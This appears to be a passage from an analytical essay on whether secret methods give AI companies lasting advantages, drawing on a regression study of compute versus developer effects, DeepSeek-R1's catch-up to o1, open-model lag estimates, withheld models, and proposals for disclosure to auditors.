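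Knowledge also leaves with employees. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind used noncompete agreements to keep some staff from joining rivals for months, and put some senior researchers on a year of paid leave. A company is unlikely to pay scientists to stay at home unless it expects them to take useful knowledge to a competitor. The length of the leave, like the six-month embargo on papers, suggests that DeepMind expects many of its secrets to lose their value within months or a year. But the length of the leave is weak evidence, because few scientists would accept a much longer ban even if the secrets stayed valuable for a decade.

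### How much computation explains

If secret methods gave some companies a large advantage, those companies should get better results from the same amount of computation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, adjusted it for guessing and converted it to log odds. Their regression divides the result into four parts, plus a constant:

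log odds of score = training computation + release period + developer + individual model

The release-period term captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others from the same period that used the same amount of computation. The last term is the remaining difference between individual models.

Ten times as much computation raises the log odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in computation. Microsoft's developer effect is 1.41, equivalent to 1.78 tenfold increases, so Microsoft needed about 60 times less computation to reach the same score as the small developers that serve as the baseline.

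Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier to computation. The table shows how they account for the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their data, to GPT-4.5, the best in the last part.

| Source of the change | Change in log odds |
|---|---|
| Training computation | +2.9 |
| Progress shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
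| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | +2.5 |

The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, while computation grew about 5,000-fold. The increase in computation alone more than accounts for the improvement, because GPT-4.5 used computation less efficiently than expected for its developer and release date.

Methods mattered much more away from the frontier. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Among the main developers' models, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, even after allowing for company and release period. Two models from the same company can therefore differ more in efficiency than most companies differ from each other.

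The developer effect also includes published methods, good data and help from larger models, so these differences do not necessarily come from secrets. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on the test, by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The regression leaves out the computation that went into the larger model, so Minitron looks more efficient than it was.

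The estimates are least precise for companies that may have the most important secrets. OpenAI's developer effect corresponds to a tenfold advantage over small developers, but its standard error is nearly as large as the effect. A rough 95% interval runs from a fifth of the small developers' efficiency to more than 500 times that efficiency. The results for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain. The uncertainty is probably so large because these companies' models used far more computation than most of the sample, so a small error in the effect of computation changes their estimates a lot.

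Secrecy also affects the data. Companies had not disclosed the size and training data of many large proprietary models, so Mertens and colleagues used LifeArchitect's estimates for 16 models. If a secret method had let OpenAI train GPT-4.5 with a tenth of the assumed computation, the true contribution of computation would be about 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the figure for the individual model would be −0.5 instead of −1.3. The regression would have counted the method's effect as an effect of scale. Computation remained the main factor when the researchers excluded the models with estimated figures, but this also removed large proprietary models, where important secrets are most likely.

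The 80–90% figure also comes from data that end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, including o1, because Mertens and colleagues had no data on the computation these models use while answering. In an analysis that included them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although computation remained the largest factor. Nearly all of the models in the data use the Transformer design, so its growing advantage, the largest source of efficiency gains up to 2023, is counted as an effect of computation. The figure is good evidence that company secrets contributed little to the frontier while developers were scaling up ordinary language models, but weak evidence about what has happened since.

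### How quickly rivals catch up

The time rivals need to match a secret advance shows more directly how large a lead it gives. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It reported that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) but did not explain the algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released DeepSeek-R1 and published its method. The model was about as good at mathematics as the December version of o1, so a rival had caught up about four months after OpenAI's announcement.

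The core of DeepSeek's method is simple. Starting from an ordinary language model, the researchers generated 16 answers to each problem and used fixed rules to check them, mainly for whether the final answer was correct. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to each answer's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of their rewards

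If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes have a stronger effect. DeepSeek trained one version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

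This episode suggests that even the method behind the largest recent steps on the Capabilities Index gave OpenAI only a short lead over at least one rival. The lead was longer than four months, though, because OpenAI had the method before it announced o1. If it had worked on the method in secret for a year before then, DeepSeek would have been 16 months behind.

DeepSeek may also have been developing a similar method already. Its researchers had published the formula above in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. If so, the four months reflect parallel work more than the time it takes to copy a secret. That would still be evidence against a long lead, because two companies would have found the method independently within months of each other. But this is a single case, and a successful reproduction is much easier to notice than an advance that no rival has matched, especially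 one its owner has not released.

Averages over many models are less vulnerable to this problem. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about three months behind the frontier in 2025 and about four months in 2026. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the delay as often less than a year. The Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-month lag equals about 3.5 points and a four-month lag about 4.7.

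A gap between open and closed models can appear to shrink on one measure but not on another. Suppose a closed model fails at 10% of tasks and an open one at 20%, and the failure rates later fall to 1% and 2%. The gap between their success rates shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1, although the open model still fails twice as often. Fogelson and colleagues prove that a gap in any score with a ceiling eventually disappears if performance never falls as computation grows, even if one developer's computation keeps growing faster than the other's. The gap may persist or grow on a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete. Measuring the lag in months mostly avoids this problem, because it compares the dates when open and closed models reached the same score.

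The lag between open and closed models reflects more than secret methods. Open models may be behind because their developers have fewer chips, and they may catch up by training on the outputs of closed models. This training can reproduce a closed model's performance without revealing its method. Still, a lag of three or four months is hard to reconcile with a secret that puts one company years ahead, unless that company isn't releasing its best models.

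### Models that companies hold back

In 2026 at least one company, Anthropic, held back its best model. Claude Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, so Anthropic restricted the full version to a small group of trusted partners, Sherwood News reported. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but kept a related model, Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners. Days later it switched off both models for everyone after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. When people could use these models therefore depended on safety and politics as well as technical progress.

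Restricting access to a model hides less than keeping it completely secret. Rivals knew that Mythos existed and knew some of what it could do. But anyone who tracked only publicly available models would have seen Anthropic's progress later than the company did, and perhaps in smaller steps.

An unreleased model could also distort citation counts. Suppose a company published hundreds of mathematical proofs written by an unreleased model. The proofs would show some of what the model could do, but not how the company had built it or when the model had reached that level. If mathematicians cited the proofs, the citations would go to mathematics papers, and the machine learning advance behind them might receive none.

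Outsiders can measure how far open developers lag behind a company's released models, but the real lag also includes the time the company kept those models secret. Suppose a company finishes a model four months before releasing it, and an open developer matches it four months after the release. The open developer is then eight months behind, or about 9 points on the Capabilities Index at the recent rate of progress. If companies hold their models back for longer, the measured lag could stay at four months while the real lag grows.

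### What companies could disclose

A dated history of a company's internal test scores would show whether its models improved at the pace its releases suggest. A 20-point jump at release could combine ten monthly gains of 2 points, while apparently steady progress could come from a 20-point gain made in one week and released in stages. The history would have to include unreleased models and use the same tests and software throughout, because new software can raise a score as much as a new model can.

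Registered forecasts would be an easier alternative. OpenAI recorded its predictions for GPT-4 on the programming test before training ended, and said it planned to do the same for more abilities before future large training runs. If companies filed such forecasts with an outside body, a large gain that matched the forecast would probably reflect gradual progress that outsiders could not see, while a gain far above it would be much better evidence of a real jump.

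Correcting for omission would require a list of withheld methods, with the date of each discovery and the amount of computation it saves. Researchers could then include them when calculating the effective number of advances. Including a huge secret advance would not necessarily make progress look more concentrated. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of efficiency gains up to 2023, the Transformer dominates and the effective number is about 1.8. Adding a secret advance as large as the Transformer would raise it to 2.7, because progress would then have two dominant sources instead of one. Adding fifty secret methods that each improved efficiency by 10% would raise it to 4.4.

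Companies would also have to disclose how much computation and data they used, so that researchers could tell whether an advance came from a better method or a larger training run. They could delay publication until the information had lost its commercial value, or show it to an auditor who published only the dates and sizes of the advances. An auditor with access to several companies could also check whether they had all found the same method, which would show whether a secret method had given any of them a lead.
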